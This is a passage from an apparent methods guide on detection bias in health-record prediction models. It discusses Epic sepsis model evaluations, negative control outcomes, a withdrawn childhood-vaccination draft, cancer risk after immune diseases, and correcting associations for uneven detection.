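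A collection-only model gives weaker evidence about whether testing affected who was recorded as diabetic. The study counted patients as diabetic only if a blood test crossed a threshold, so someone who wasn't tested could not become a case. A model with just age, sex and average HbA1c reached 0.82, nearly as high as the full model. High HbA1c is a real warning sign of diabetes, but a doctor may also repeat the test sooner for a patient whose last result was just below the threshold, and so find diabetes earlier. In that case, the earlier test's result raises the chance of detection, not the fact that the test was done, and a collection-only model leaves out results. Bernstorff and colleagues checked whether the people counted as free of diabetes had just had no further tests, and found that this did not explain the results. Their check makes a large distortion less likely, but it doesn't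 show that high-risk and low-risk patients were tested equally often.

Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, found a higher score from collection patterns alone. They trained a neural network on 2.8 million laboratory results from 3,905 patients with ovarian cancer or multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, at a hospital in Munich. The network predicted which of 162 complications would newly appear in a patient's records within two years, with an average AUROC of 0.734. A model given only the number of measurements and the period they covered scored 0.649, nearly two-thirds of the way from chance (0.5) to the full model's score.

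Sicker patients have both more tests and worse results, so the collection pattern and the test results carry much of the same information. The comparison therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of the full model's accuracy comes from collection. Lübberstedt and colleagues also took steps to keep the collection pattern out of the full model. They used only 39 routine tests, averaged repeat results from the same day, and filled in missing results so that the model could not tell which tests a doctor had ordered. Many of these tests come in fixed panels, so a sodium result often means only that someone ordered the panel, not that they had a specific concern about sodium.

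A second control shuffled which test's results went into which input, so that a sodium value might go into the haemoglobin input. The amount of testing stayed the same, but the AUROC fell to 0.57, so the model depends on what the tests measure. That score is also below the counts-only model's 0.649, which suggests that the full model used the amount of testing less effectively than the counts-only model did. However, the misplaced values could also have lowered the score by pushing predictions in the wrong direction.

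They also removed complications recorded soon after the last blood test, since those tests might have been part of the diagnosis. With a 90-day gap, the AUROC for death barely changed, from 0.697 to 0.696, while for bacterial infections it fell by 0.062. Diabetes had the lowest AUROC, at 0.589. All eight groups of complications stayed above chance even with a 180-day gap, but for several of them fewer than about half of the cases remained. For conditions that recur, the gap also changes what is being predicted, because many patients who had an infection within 90 days had another later, and the rule removed them too.

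A gap of this kind deals with tests done just before a diagnosis. It does less to address the possibility that some patients have more tests year after year, which gives doctors more chances to notice failing kidneys or high blood sugar. Lübberstedt and colleagues argue that errors in the diagnosis codes are largely unrelated to the laboratory results and would therefore make the model look worse. That seems doubtful for kidney disease and diabetes, which doctors diagnose largely from laboratory results. For these conditions, the counts-only score could reflect how sick patients are, how closely they are monitored, or both.

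### High and low scores

The three AUROCs are most useful together. The figures below are invented, with a full model that scores 0.80 each time.

| Collection-only | Values-only | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.60 | The collection pattern can supply nearly all of the accuracy, and the values add little |
| 0.76 | 0.77 | The two overlap, and the scores cannot tell which one the full model relies on |
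| 0.55 | 0.79 | The full model gets little from the collection pattern, but the values may still affect who receives a diagnosis |

A high collection-only score shows that how staff collected the data is related to the recorded outcome. There are at least three possible reasons: sicker people have more tests, people with more tests have more chances of a diagnosis, or doctors already suspect the disease. Only the second distorts the outcome. The first can be useful, as in the Boston study. The reviewer can distinguish them by lengthening the gap between the predictors and the outcome, or by changing the outcome to one that doesn't depend on testing, such as death.

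A high score is also weak evidence about any one recommended predictor. If a model recommends low potassium, the reviewer can compare three versions of that predictor: whether potassium was measured, its value among people who had the test, and both together. If "potassium measured" predicts the outcome as well as "low potassium" does, the predictor is probably a sign of medical attention. If the value still separates patients by outcome among those who had the test, it adds information beyond whether the test was done, although that group may be unusual, as the ECG study by Schubert and colleagues showed.

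A low score is reassuring only about the collection facts included in the model. Suppose everyone in groups A and B from the two-group example has had exactly one blood-pressure reading. A collection-only model would score 0.50 because the pattern is the same for everyone. But doctors would still find twice as many of group A's cases as group B's, and a full model that includes group membership would learn that false difference.

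### Sepsis predictions before doctors act

A reviewer can also use timing to test whether a model relies on doctors' suspicion of the disease. The reviewer finds when doctors first acted as if they suspected it, removes all later predictions, and scores the model again. Sepsis is the best-studied case, because hospitals want early warnings and doctors' actions leave clear traces in the records.

Epic, a US health-record software company, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model updated each patient's risk score every 20 minutes, and its inputs included antibiotic orders. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time, then repeated this with earlier cutoffs.

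| Predictions included | Epic model | Model without doctors' orders |
|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | – |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before doctors first ordered fluids, antibiotics, a lactate test or a blood culture | 0.47 | 0.51 |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had taken at least one of these actions before the patient met the criteria. Most of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from predictions made after doctors had responded.

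The last column shows a comparison model that Kamran and colleagues built from vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar information. It also lost accuracy when they moved the cut-off earlier. Early in a stay there is less data and the illness has had less time to develop, so the task is harder for any model. The Epic model's accuracy fell by 0.15 and the comparison model's by 0.09. The difference is consistent with reliance on doctors' orders, but that reliance probably doesn't explain the Epic model's whole fall.

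An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the model in other clinical settings and published on its benefits for patients. But independent estimates of its accuracy before sepsis develops are modest. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65.

Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different type of algorithm that hospitals can tune to their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for this version, based on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. At Michigan, where the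 earlier study took place, the AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. When the model correctly flagged a patient, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors acted, depending on the health system.

The new version therefore does not rely only on doctors' orders. But several features of these evaluations make its scores higher than they would be for the patients who matter most.

The first is the mix of patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version on 198,494 visits in another health system and found an AUROC of 0.89. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Part of the overall score comes from distinguishing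 people who need a hospital bed from people who don't, which doctors can generally do without help.

Dutta and colleagues also report that the score did not fall when they kept only predictions made before the first culture or antibiotic order. This result is almost guaranteed under their main definition of sepsis, which dates its start from the culture or antibiotics. When they used the first lactate order as the cutoff instead, the AUROC dropped to 0.75, yet they conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly before doctors recognised sepsis. The drop could mean that the model relies on the lactate test, but average precision, which tends to rise when the condition is more common, went up at the same time. This suggests that the comparison had shifted towards sicker patients, who are harder to tell apart.

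Exclusions can also affect measured accuracy. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour for patients without a blood count, and left out those who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The published accuracy therefore does not cover some patients for whom a basic test was not yet available.

The scoring method can have an even larger effect than the collection process. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) scored the second version in two ways at three hospitals near Boston. Using each patient's highest score gave an AUROC of 0.86, while checking each hour's score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave 0.62. One reason is that patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours,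 compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had less time to reach a high score by chance. Other hospitals found a smaller gap, with hourly or similar scoring giving 0.75 to 0.86, and Tuttle and colleagues used a version not tuned to local data. Even so, comparing a full model with a collection-only model is meaningless unless both are scored the same way.

The most fundamental problem is the definition of sepsis. The most common research definition, Sepsis-3, requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection, and the evaluations use a culture and antibiotics as evidence of suspicion. If doctors never suspect an infection, the patient counts as not having sepsis, even if they have it. Removing late predictions addresses the problem with the predictors but doesn't change how the outcome is defined. The second version's strong results show that it can predict, a few hours ahead,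 whom doctors will treat for sepsis, but they cannot show that it finds patients doctors would have missed.

A sepsis warning issued three hours before a patient meets the Sepsis-3 definition may come after a good doctor would already have started antibiotics. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the definition.

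### The dispute over informative presence

Researchers disagree about how to handle informative presence once they find it. Agniel and colleagues object to treating it as noise. In their view, a test order at 4 am reflects a doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, most of which is recorded nowhere else. A model that discards the order loses that judgement. They suggest that researchers with insurance data but no test results could use short intervals between tests to infer which results were abnormal. Lübberstedt and colleagues similarly call the availability and timing of tests part of the signal.

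Prasad and colleagues argue that the same information can be dangerous in a warning system. If a model has learned that patients without a lactate test rarely have sepsis, it will assign a low risk to someone whose doctor has overlooked the disease. The doctor may find this reassuring and delay the test further, which keeps the risk score low. They call this an "awareness deadlock". They cite a sepsis model with an AUROC of at least 0.93 whose developers replaced every missing result with −9,999 because this improved performance. Since high lactate is the warning sign, this replacement makes a missing lactate test look like an impossibly healthy result.

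A model can score well and still be useless for finding sepsis that doctors missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order a test for everyone they suspect has it, which includes 80 of the 100 patients with sepsis and 90 of the 900 without. A model that uses only whether a test was ordered has an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.80 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.85. Among the 830 patients without an order, its AUROC is 0.50 because it gives them all the same score. It assigns the 20 patients whom doctors missed its lowest risk, 2.4%, compared with 47% for patients with an order.

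Both sides are right about the numbers and disagree mostly about what the model should add. Doctors' suspicions are useful to a hospital forecasting its need for beds, to the insurer budgeting for diagnosed cases, and to a study that needs a rough measure of how sick patients are. A warning system is useful only when it gives doctors information they don't already have, and the 0.85 in the example has no value for that purpose.

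Dropping every predictor that depends on suspicion lowers a model's performance. The vital-signs model by Prasad and colleagues scored 0.77 in patients held back from training. Adding a yes-or-no item for major chronic illness and the answers to three simple questions raised this to 0.83. But one of the questions was whether anyone had documented a concern about bacterial infection before the patient arrived, for example at a referring clinic, so some of the improvement may come from another doctor's suspicion. Prasad and colleagues also suggest a more modest use for such a model, which is to prompt staff to consider a lactate test. With that use, a patient with no result would be considered for testing instead of getting a low score.

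A developer who keeps informative presence in a model can at least report accuracy separately for patients whom nobody suspected of having the condition. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* describes one way to do this, dividing sepsis cases by whether staff ordered a sepsis screen or a blood culture within 30 minutes of the patient's first assessment. If a model performs well on the cases without an early order, its predictions do more than reproduce the first doctor's suspicion. This check still covers only people whose sepsis someone eventually recognised, and if the model correctly flags a case that nobody recognised, the flag counts as a false alarm.

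## Testing predictors against outcomes they should not affect

A collection-only model cannot show whether doctors are more likely to find the disease in people with a particular characteristic. A reviewer can test this with a second condition that the characteristic should not affect but that doctors find in the same way. If the characteristic is also associated with the second condition, uneven detection is a likely reason.

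Epidemiologists call the second condition a negative control outcome. The idea comes from the laboratory, where a researcher may repeat an experiment without the active ingredient, or measure something the ingredient cannot affect. If the effect still appears, it must come from something else. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2010 paper by Lipsitch and colleagues with popularising the term in epidemiology. Lipsitch and colleagues require the control to have no causal link with the exposure under study and to be open to the same bias as the outcome of interest.

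### Why a control reveals uneven detection

Without false positives, a predictor's recorded risk ratio again combines true risk and detection:

recorded ratio = (q₁ / q₀) × (p₁ / p₀).

For a good control, the true risk is the same with and without the predictor, so q₁ / q₀ is 1 and the recorded ratio equals the detection ratio, p₁ / p₀. This ratio also applies to the target only if the predictor changes the chance of detection by a similar factor for both conditions.

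Judging predictors requires a stricter version of the first condition. The control outcome should share the way doctors find the target, but as few of its causes as possible. For example, carrying a lighter does not cause bladder cancer, but smoking does, so people who carry lighters get it more often. A reviewer who used bladder cancer as the control when testing lighters as a predictor of lung cancer would see an association and wrongly attribute it to how doctors find the cancers. A researcher who wants to detect confounding instead needs a control that shares the target's causes.

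Predictors can also serve as controls, which epidemiologists call negative control exposures. A control predictor should enter the data the same way as the recommended one but have no real link with the target. For example, a reviewer judging sinusitis as a predictor of stroke could try treatment for warts, another minor complaint that people may or may not take to a family doctor. If wart treatment also predicts recorded strokes, how often people see doctors is the likely reason. The model should also include sinusitis. Otherwise, if sinusitis really raised the risk of stroke, wart treatment could predict strokes just because people who often see doctors tend to have codes for both conditions.

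Control predictors can also test for bias in who enters a dataset. In *Negative Controls to Detect Selection Bias and Measurement Bias in Epidemiologic Studies*, Arnold, Ercumen and colleagues (2016) describe a study of contaminated drinking water, birth defects and childhood cancers. A media campaign had encouraged families to contact the researchers, and parents who suspected the water had harmed their child may have been more likely to do so.

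### How closely the control must match

Núñez and Matthews go through several published and hypothetical controls and judge whether each one shares the target's route to detection.

| Predictor | Target | Control | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a statin | Diabetes | Peptic ulcer | Good for diabetes that causes symptoms, poor for diabetes found by screening |
| Staying on a drug that raises potassium | High blood potassium | Bone fracture | Poor, because high potassium is usually silent and fractures hurt |
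| Staying on a drug that raises potassium | High blood potassium | Cholesterol or liver test results | Better, because these also depend on routine blood tests |
| Covid-19 vaccination | Covid-19 with symptoms | Influenza with symptoms | Good, except perhaps at the peak of the pandemic |
| Any treatment that does not affect fractures | Major stroke | Major traumatic fracture | Good, because both need immediate hospital care |

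The target itself can also serve as the control outcome during a period when the predictor cannot yet have affected it. Covid-19 vaccines do not protect people in the first days after the injection, so a difference in recorded infections between vaccinated and unvaccinated people during the first two weeks probably reflects bias. This control is detected in exactly the same way as the target, but few predictors have such a period.

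A partly matched control can reveal bias in how the data were collected, but it can't rule that bias out. If statin users have more recorded ulcers, they probably have more chances to receive other diagnoses too. If they don't, they may still be screened for diabetes more often, which ulcer records wouldn't show because diabetes tests don't detect ulcers.

If the stroke model's outcome includes only severe strokes, major fractures would be a reasonable control, except for judging accidental injury as a predictor. Mild strokes need a control that people might also ignore at first. One candidate is Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness of one side of the face that patients often mistake for a stroke. But diabetes raises the risk of both conditions, so Bell's palsy would be a poor control for judging diabetes as a predictor.

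### Choosing controls before seeing the results

A reviewer who sees the results before choosing a control can find one among hundreds of diagnosis codes to support almost any conclusion. The steps below adapt Bots and colleagues' guidance to detection bias.

1. Write down the suspected bias and its expected direction, such as "people with sinusitis codes see doctors more often, so their ratios will be too high".
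2. List conditions with no known link to the predictor. For a drug, this means conditions that are absent from the product label and that large studies, case reports and animal experiments have not connected with it.
3. Remove conditions that share a cause with the predictor, unless the model adjusts for that cause.
4. Answer the five tracing questions for each remaining condition, and keep those whose answers resemble the target's.
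5. Count the events for each control in the whole dataset, without splitting them by the predictor.
6. Decide what result will count as no association, for example a 95% confidence interval that lies entirely between 0.8 and 1.25.
7. Rank the controls by how well they match the target, so that a disagreement between them does not leave the reviewer free to pick a favourite.
8. Repeat the original analysis with the same people and adjustments, changing only the outcome.

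Researchers who use negative controls often skip the most important step, which is explaining why the control should share the bias of the main analysis. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, in which researchers gave this explanation in only 4.3% of papers. In 43.5%, they did not specify what type of bias they were trying to address.

Núñez and Matthews note that no formal guidance exists on how common a control should be, but the margin in step 6 implies a minimum number of events for step 5. With two groups of equal size and an estimate of exactly 1, the interval fits between 0.8 and 1.25 only if each group has at least about 155 events. An estimate slightly above or below 1 requires more events.

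### A ratio of 2.0 for the target and 1.8 for the control

Suppose a model recommends sinusitis as a predictor of type 2 diabetes. The reviewer chooses an underactive thyroid as the control outcome, because doctors often find it and diabetes through blood tests at the same visits. The reviewer compares 20,000 people who have a sinusitis code with 20,000 similar people who don't.

| | Sinusitis code | No sinusitis code | Ratio (95% interval) |
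|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded diabetes | 800 (4.0%) | 400 (2.0%) | 2.0 (1.78 to 2.25) |
| Recorded underactive thyroid | 360 (1.8%) | 200 (1.0%) | 1.8 (1.52 to 2.14) |

If sinusitis has no real link with thyroid disease, the ratio of 1.8 comes from differences in detection. For example, each group might have 500 people with an underactive thyroid, of whom doctors find 72% in the first group and 40% in the second. If the same percentages applied to diabetes, the true numbers of cases would be about 1,111 and 1,000, a ratio of only 1.1. Most of the apparent association with diabetes would then come from detection, so the reviewer should not treat sinusitis as a strong predictor of diabetes itself.

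The calculation depends on the detection ratio being the same for both conditions. The ratio could differ because doctors might check blood sugar at nearly every visit but thyroid function only when a patient complains of tiredness. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, call the equivalent assumption for confounding restrictive and probably unrealistic. The 1.8 is best taken as strong evidence that detection is uneven and a rough guide to how uneven.

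If the thyroid ratio had been 1.0, with a similarly narrow interval, uneven testing at these visits would be unlikely to explain the diabetes ratio of 2.0. If the thyroid ratio had been 1.8 and the diabetes ratio 5, uneven testing would probably have inflated a real association.

### How controls mislead

With too few events, a control can fail to reveal a problem with a predictor. With 1,000 people in each group, the same percentages would give 18 and 10 thyroid cases. The ratio would still be 1.8, but its confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 3.9. A researcher might report "no significant association" and conclude that detection was equal in the two groups, although the data are compatible with a nearly fourfold difference.

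Two biases can also cancel each other out. Suppose people who see doctors often receive preventive treatment that lowers their true risk of the control condition by 30%, while doctors are 1.4 times as likely to find the condition in them. The recorded ratio is 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98, which looks like no bias. If the treatment does not prevent the target, the target's ratio would still be too high by a factor of 1.4. Penning de Vries and Groenwold also point out that a small bias in the control can accompany a large one in the target, so a null result cannot prove that the target's ratio is sound, even in a very large study.

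Controls that should show a ratio of 1 are sometimes poor at detecting errors that push ratios towards 1, such as random coding mistakes. If half of the family histories were never recorded, family history would look like a weaker predictor of every outcome, but the control would still show 1. For such cases, Bots and colleagues suggest positive controls, which are outcomes with a well-established link to the predictor. For example, if smoking doesn't predict lung cancer in a dataset, something is wrong with the data.

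Using more controls helps with some of these problems and creates others. If a reviewer tests each of 40 predictors against three controls, about six of the 120 comparisons will cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. Averaging the ratios from several controls can hide bias if some are above 1 and others below.

Schuemie and colleagues developed an approach that uses dozens of controls (37 and 67 in their two original examples), which need not each match the target closely. The controls' ratios show how much ratios for unrelated things typically differ from 1 in a particular dataset. If 95% of them fell between 1.1 and 2.3, a ratio of 2.0 for the target would be unremarkable. Bots and colleagues warn that this approach works only if the controls as a group reflect the target's biases, and that it makes real associations easier to miss.

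### Death and severe disease

Some outcomes, most clearly death, are almost always recorded. If a predictor is strongly associated with diagnoses of a disease but not with deaths from it, detection may explain the difference. Records of death from any cause are more complete than records of death from a particular cause, because doctors are more likely to name a disease on a death certificate if they already knew the patient had it.

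However, a comparison of deaths from any cause can miss a real effect. Suppose a predictor really doubles the risk of dying from a disease that causes 5% of deaths. The ratio for all deaths would be 0.95 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05, which most studies could not distinguish from 1. Early detection can also lower the death rate in the closely watched group, and many conditions rarely kill anyone. An association with death also doesn't prove that a predictor is free of detection bias. In the Boston study, whether a blood test had been ordered was itself a predictor of death.

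Comparing mild and severe cases of the same disease can provide a finer test. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 mild and 100 severe cases, and doctors watch one group more closely.

| | Closely watched group | Other group | Recorded ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases found | 600 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 2.0 |
| Severe cases found | 98 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 1.03 |
| All cases found | 698 | 395 | 1.8 |

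A predictor that doubled the true risk of every stage would show a ratio of about 2 or more in both of the first two rows. A ratio that falls towards 1 as severity rises therefore suggests that the predictor is related to detection rather than true risk. Reviewers can apply the same idea to the circumstances of diagnosis. Routine screening finds diabetes in people with no symptoms, so the cases it finds depend heavily on who attends, whereas almost everyone who has a dangerous blood-sugar crisis receives a correct diagnosis.

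This pattern can have other causes. A characteristic may really affect only a mild form of the disease, or close monitoring may catch cases early enough to keep them from becoming severe. An association that persists for severe disease is also ambiguous. Núñez and Matthews suggest that it may reflect confounding, because severe outcomes such as cancer and death probably have more unmeasured causes.

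When people report their own symptoms, uneven detection can also make a ratio too low. Núñez and Matthews discuss a randomised trial of wearing surgical masks in public. After 14 days, participants filled in a questionnaire about respiratory symptoms. Those assigned to masks reported fewer symptoms, and the benefit was largest among people who already believed that masks work. They may have felt protected, which made them less likely to attribute a vague symptom to an infection.

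### Vaccinated children and visits to the doctor

An unpublished draft from Henry Ford Health, a hospital group in Detroit, illustrates how much the number of medical visits can matter when comparing diagnoses. *Impact of Childhood Vaccination on Short and Long-Term Chronic Health Outcomes*, by Lamerato, Chatfield and colleagues, compared 16,511 children who had received at least one vaccine with 1,957 who had received none. The vaccinated children were diagnosed with new chronic conditions at 2.54 times the rate of the unvaccinated children. They also averaged seven medical visits a year, while the unvaccinated children averaged two.

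The draft became widely known through a US Senate hearing and a documentary. Henry Ford Health's *Fact-Check* (2025) states that the organisation abandoned the paper after the first internal review found serious flaws in the data and methods. Munblit, Buonsenso and colleagues (2026), in *Vaccines, Bias, and the Perils of Non-peer-reviewed Studies*, argue that the results reflect differences in opportunity for diagnosis, because the excess appears in common, mild conditions but not in rare, severe ones. They add that decades of research have found no credible link between routine childhood vaccination and chronic disease.

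| Condition | Hazard ratio, vaccinated vs unvaccinated (95% interval) | Cases among unvaccinated children |
|---|---|---|
| Speech disorder | 4.47 (2.05 to 9.74) | 6 |
| Asthma | 4.29 (3.26 to 5.65) | 52 |
| Food allergy | 1.40 (0.97 to 2.02) | 30 |
| Cancer | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.59) | 13 |
| Neurological disorder | 0.83 (0.46 to 1.51) | 12 |
| Autoimmune disease | 5.96 (1.48 to 24.11) | 2 |

The severity pattern is real but inconsistent. Asthma attacks, which often need urgent care, had a hazard ratio of 5.82, while eczema, which is common and usually mild, had a hazard ratio of 1.31. Several of the severe conditions have too few cases to support either side. For example, none of the unvaccinated children had diabetes, but at the vaccinated group's rate one would expect only about 2.5 cases, and zero would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

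Ear infections are a more informative outcome because vaccination has no plausible way to multiply them, and the pneumococcal vaccine prevents some, so they can serve as a negative control. Their hazard ratio was 7.00, the highest in the table. This is also more than the 3.5-fold difference in average visits, so visits may not fully explain it. Munblit and colleagues note that the analysis did not adjust for childcare attendance, and children in nurseries catch more infections.

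Lamerato and colleagues used cancer as their control outcome and took the lack of an association as a sign that confounding was limited. Cancer is a poor control for detection bias, because a child with cancer usually ends up in hospital however rarely the family sees a doctor. The observed ratios, near 1 for cancer and above 4 for asthma, are what uneven detection would produce. But the cancer codes look doubtful. About 1% of vaccinated children had one over a median follow-up of under three years, far above the usual rate of childhood cancer. Many of the codes may stand for benign growths or suspected tumours, so the cancer result is weak evidence for either limited confounding or uneven detection.

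Lamerato and colleagues also point out that unvaccinated children with a chronic condition averaged almost five visits a year, and they infer that parents sought care when a child was ill. But this average covers only children with a diagnosis, so a child with undiagnosed asthma would count among the healthy children with few visits.

Excluding children who had never had a visit lowered the hazard ratio from 2.54 to 1.87. The paper describes this as consistent with the main result, but it removed nearly half of the excess hazard. The restriction treats a child with one visit the same as a child with 30, so detection could still account for part of the rest. Unmeasured differences between families probably contribute too, as does follow-up, which was about twice as long for vaccinated children.

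### Cancer after an immune disease

When people first come under regular medical care, doctors may find diseases that have gone unnoticed for years. If an association is strongest soon after care begins and then fades, that suggests it reflects this detection. An association that fades but doesn't disappear is harder to interpret.

Giordani, Pirtoli and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer Association in Patients with Immune-Mediated Inflammatory Diseases*, followed 54,896 Italian hospital patients with conditions such as rheumatoid arthritis and lupus. Their comparison group was 301,126 patients in hospital for injury or poisoning. The odds ratio for a first cancer was 1.83 in the first year, then fell steadily and was 1.20 from the fifth year onwards. They suggested that inflammation was driving the cancers and that treating it might reduce the risk.

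Gumustepe and Gumustepe (2026), in *Interpreting the Early Cancer Peak in Immune-Mediated Inflammatory Diseases*, offered two other explanations for the early peak. Patients with immune diseases have frequent blood tests and scans, which can reveal silent cancers. Some cancers also cause immune symptoms before anyone finds the tumour, so the cancer may have led to the immune diagnosis. Giordani, Pirtoli and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Gumustepe, A.; Gumustepe, E*, accepted that both could contribute. But they argued that an early excess caused by detection alone would end once doctors had found the existing silent cancers, whereas the excess in their data lasted into the fifth year.

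That argument holds only if every cancer eventually enters the records in both groups. Suppose two groups of equal size each develop 100 cancers a year. Eighty cause symptoms and enter the records that year. The other 20 are silent and slow-growing, and only monitoring finds them. Each group starts with 100 silent cancers from the previous five years. Doctors monitor only one group and find half of its silent cancers each year. For simplicity, nobody dies or leaves.

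| Year | Silent cancers in monitored group | Found by monitoring | Recorded cancers, monitored | Recorded cancers, comparison | Ratio | Odds ratio in the Italian study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 140 | 80 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 120 | 80 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 110 | 80 | 1.38 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 50 | 25 | 105 | 80 | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 45 | 22.5 | 102.5 | 80 | 1.28 | 1.20 |

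The true risk is identical in both groups, but the ratio settles at 100 / 80 = 1.25 and stays there as long as the monitoring continues. The inputs are invented, and different ones would give a different curve, so the close fit is not evidence that detection explains the Italian results. The example shows only that an odds ratio of 1.20 in the fifth year does not rule out detection.

A smaller lasting excess can appear even if every cancer eventually causes symptoms. If monitoring brings diagnoses forward by two years, the cancers diagnosed in the monitored group each year are ones that would otherwise have been diagnosed when the patients were two years older. If cancer risk rises by 8% with each year of age, the ratio of the diagnosis rate in monitored patients to that in unmonitored patients stays at 1.08² ≈ 1.17.

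The study's design makes a lasting difference in detection more likely. Giordani and colleagues counted cancers only from hospital discharge records, in any diagnosis position. Someone who returns to hospital regularly for lupus has more chances to have a cancer recorded than someone who once broke a leg. They also excluded from the comparison group anyone who received an immune diagnosis during follow-up, which may have removed some of the people with the most hospital contact.

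There is also some evidence of a real excess. Lung cancer, which seldom goes undetected for five years, had an odds ratio of 1.74, although the study had no data on smoking. Leukaemia and lymphoma had a ratio of 1.98, which may reflect long-term immune activation, though regular blood counts could also find some of these cancers early. Breast, cervical and liver cancer showed no clear excess, which counts against a general increase in detection. The breast and cervical results are weaker evidence against it, because screening programmes look for these cancers in women with and without immune diseases.

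Timing can also mislead in the other direction. An early peak may be real, as with a blood clot in the weeks after surgery, or it may come from the suspicion route, as when a hidden cancer causes the joint pain that brings someone to hospital. Measuring time from the wrong event can also blur the peak. In the Italian study, the first year was counted from a hospital stay in 2018, but some patients had received their immune diagnosis up to five years earlier. In the vaccination draft, the hazard ratio rose from 2.84 among children enrolled for at least one year to 4.05 among those enrolled for at least five. A persistent difference in visits could contribute to this rise, because speech and attention problems are often noticed only after the first few years of life.

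Gumustepe and Gumustepe proposed leaving out cancers found in the first 12 to 24 months. This would remove much of the backlog and many of the cancers that caused the immune symptoms, but not the effect of continuing surveillance. In the worked example, the ratio is still 1.32 for years three to five combined. A better test would compare the immune patients with people who have another chronic disease, unrelated to cancer, and who go to hospital equally often for similar blood tests and scans.

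## Calculating how much of an association detection could explain

A negative control can show that doctors detect disease more readily in one group than in another. The reviewer can then use quantitative bias analysis to estimate how much of the predictor's association would remain if detection were equal. The reviewer assumes detection probabilities for people with and without the predictor, then calculates the true association that would have produced the records.

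Researchers seldom make this calculation. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 565 medical studies, of which 44% mentioned measurement error. Only 7% of those investigated or corrected it. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, encourages researchers to replace general remarks about bias with numerical estimates, partly because people reason poorly about uncertainty.

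### Dividing by the detection ratio

If there are no false positives, the recorded risk ratio is the true ratio multiplied by the detection ratio, p₁ / p₀. Therefore

true ratio = recorded ratio / (p₁ / p₀).

Suppose a predictor has a recorded ratio of 3.0, and doctors find 60% of cases among people who have it and 40% among people who don't. The detection ratio is 1.5, so the true ratio is 2.0.

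The division is exact only if false positives are negligible in both groups, the predictor's own values are accurate, and the detection probabilities describe the same comparison as the recorded ratio. If the model adjusts for age, for example, p₁ and p₀ should apply to people of the same age. Even when these conditions hold, the resulting association may reflect confounding.

False positives can create an association on their own if their rates differ between the groups. Suppose 2% of each group has a disease and doctors find half the cases in both. If they also misdiagnose 2% of healthy people in the first group and 0.5% in the second, the recorded risks are 2.96% and 1.49%, a ratio of 2.0. The detection ratio is 1, so dividing by it does not remove the false association. *Writing a discussion section* notes that false positives cause more bias than missed cases when the misrecorded characteristic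 is uncommon.

*Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) proves a version of the rule that allows for false positives. If the true ratio is at least 1, it is no smaller than the recorded ratio divided by the larger of the detection ratio and the ratio of the two false-positive rates. In the example, the false-positive ratio is 4, so the lower limit is 2.0 / 4 = 0.5, which is too low to rule out a true ratio of 1. It also follows that uneven recording can fully explain a recorded ratio of 3.0 only if the detection ratio or the false-positive ratio is at least 3.0.

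### Predictors that are records of past events

Simple division also doesn't work when the predictor is a history, such as a known family history of cancer, because missed diagnoses affect who appears to have one. Sharvit and Mandel model this case with a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each possible next state depends only on the current state.

The model divides time into intervals. In each interval an event may happen, and it may go undetected. Each person has a true history, the time since their last event, and a recorded history, the time since their last detected event. If each history has five states, state 1 means an event in the latest interval and state 5 means no event in the last four. The histories of one invented person might develop as follows.

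| Interval | What happens | True history | Recorded history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | Event, detected | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | No event | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Event, missed | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | No event | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | No event | 3 | 5 |

By the end, the records show no recent history, although the person had an event two intervals earlier.

The true history determines the chance of the next event, with a separate probability q for each state. The recorded history determines the chance of detecting that event, p, because doctors can respond only to a history they know about. Detecting an event resets the recorded history to 1, which changes the chance of detecting the next event. Predictive policing can create a similar loop.

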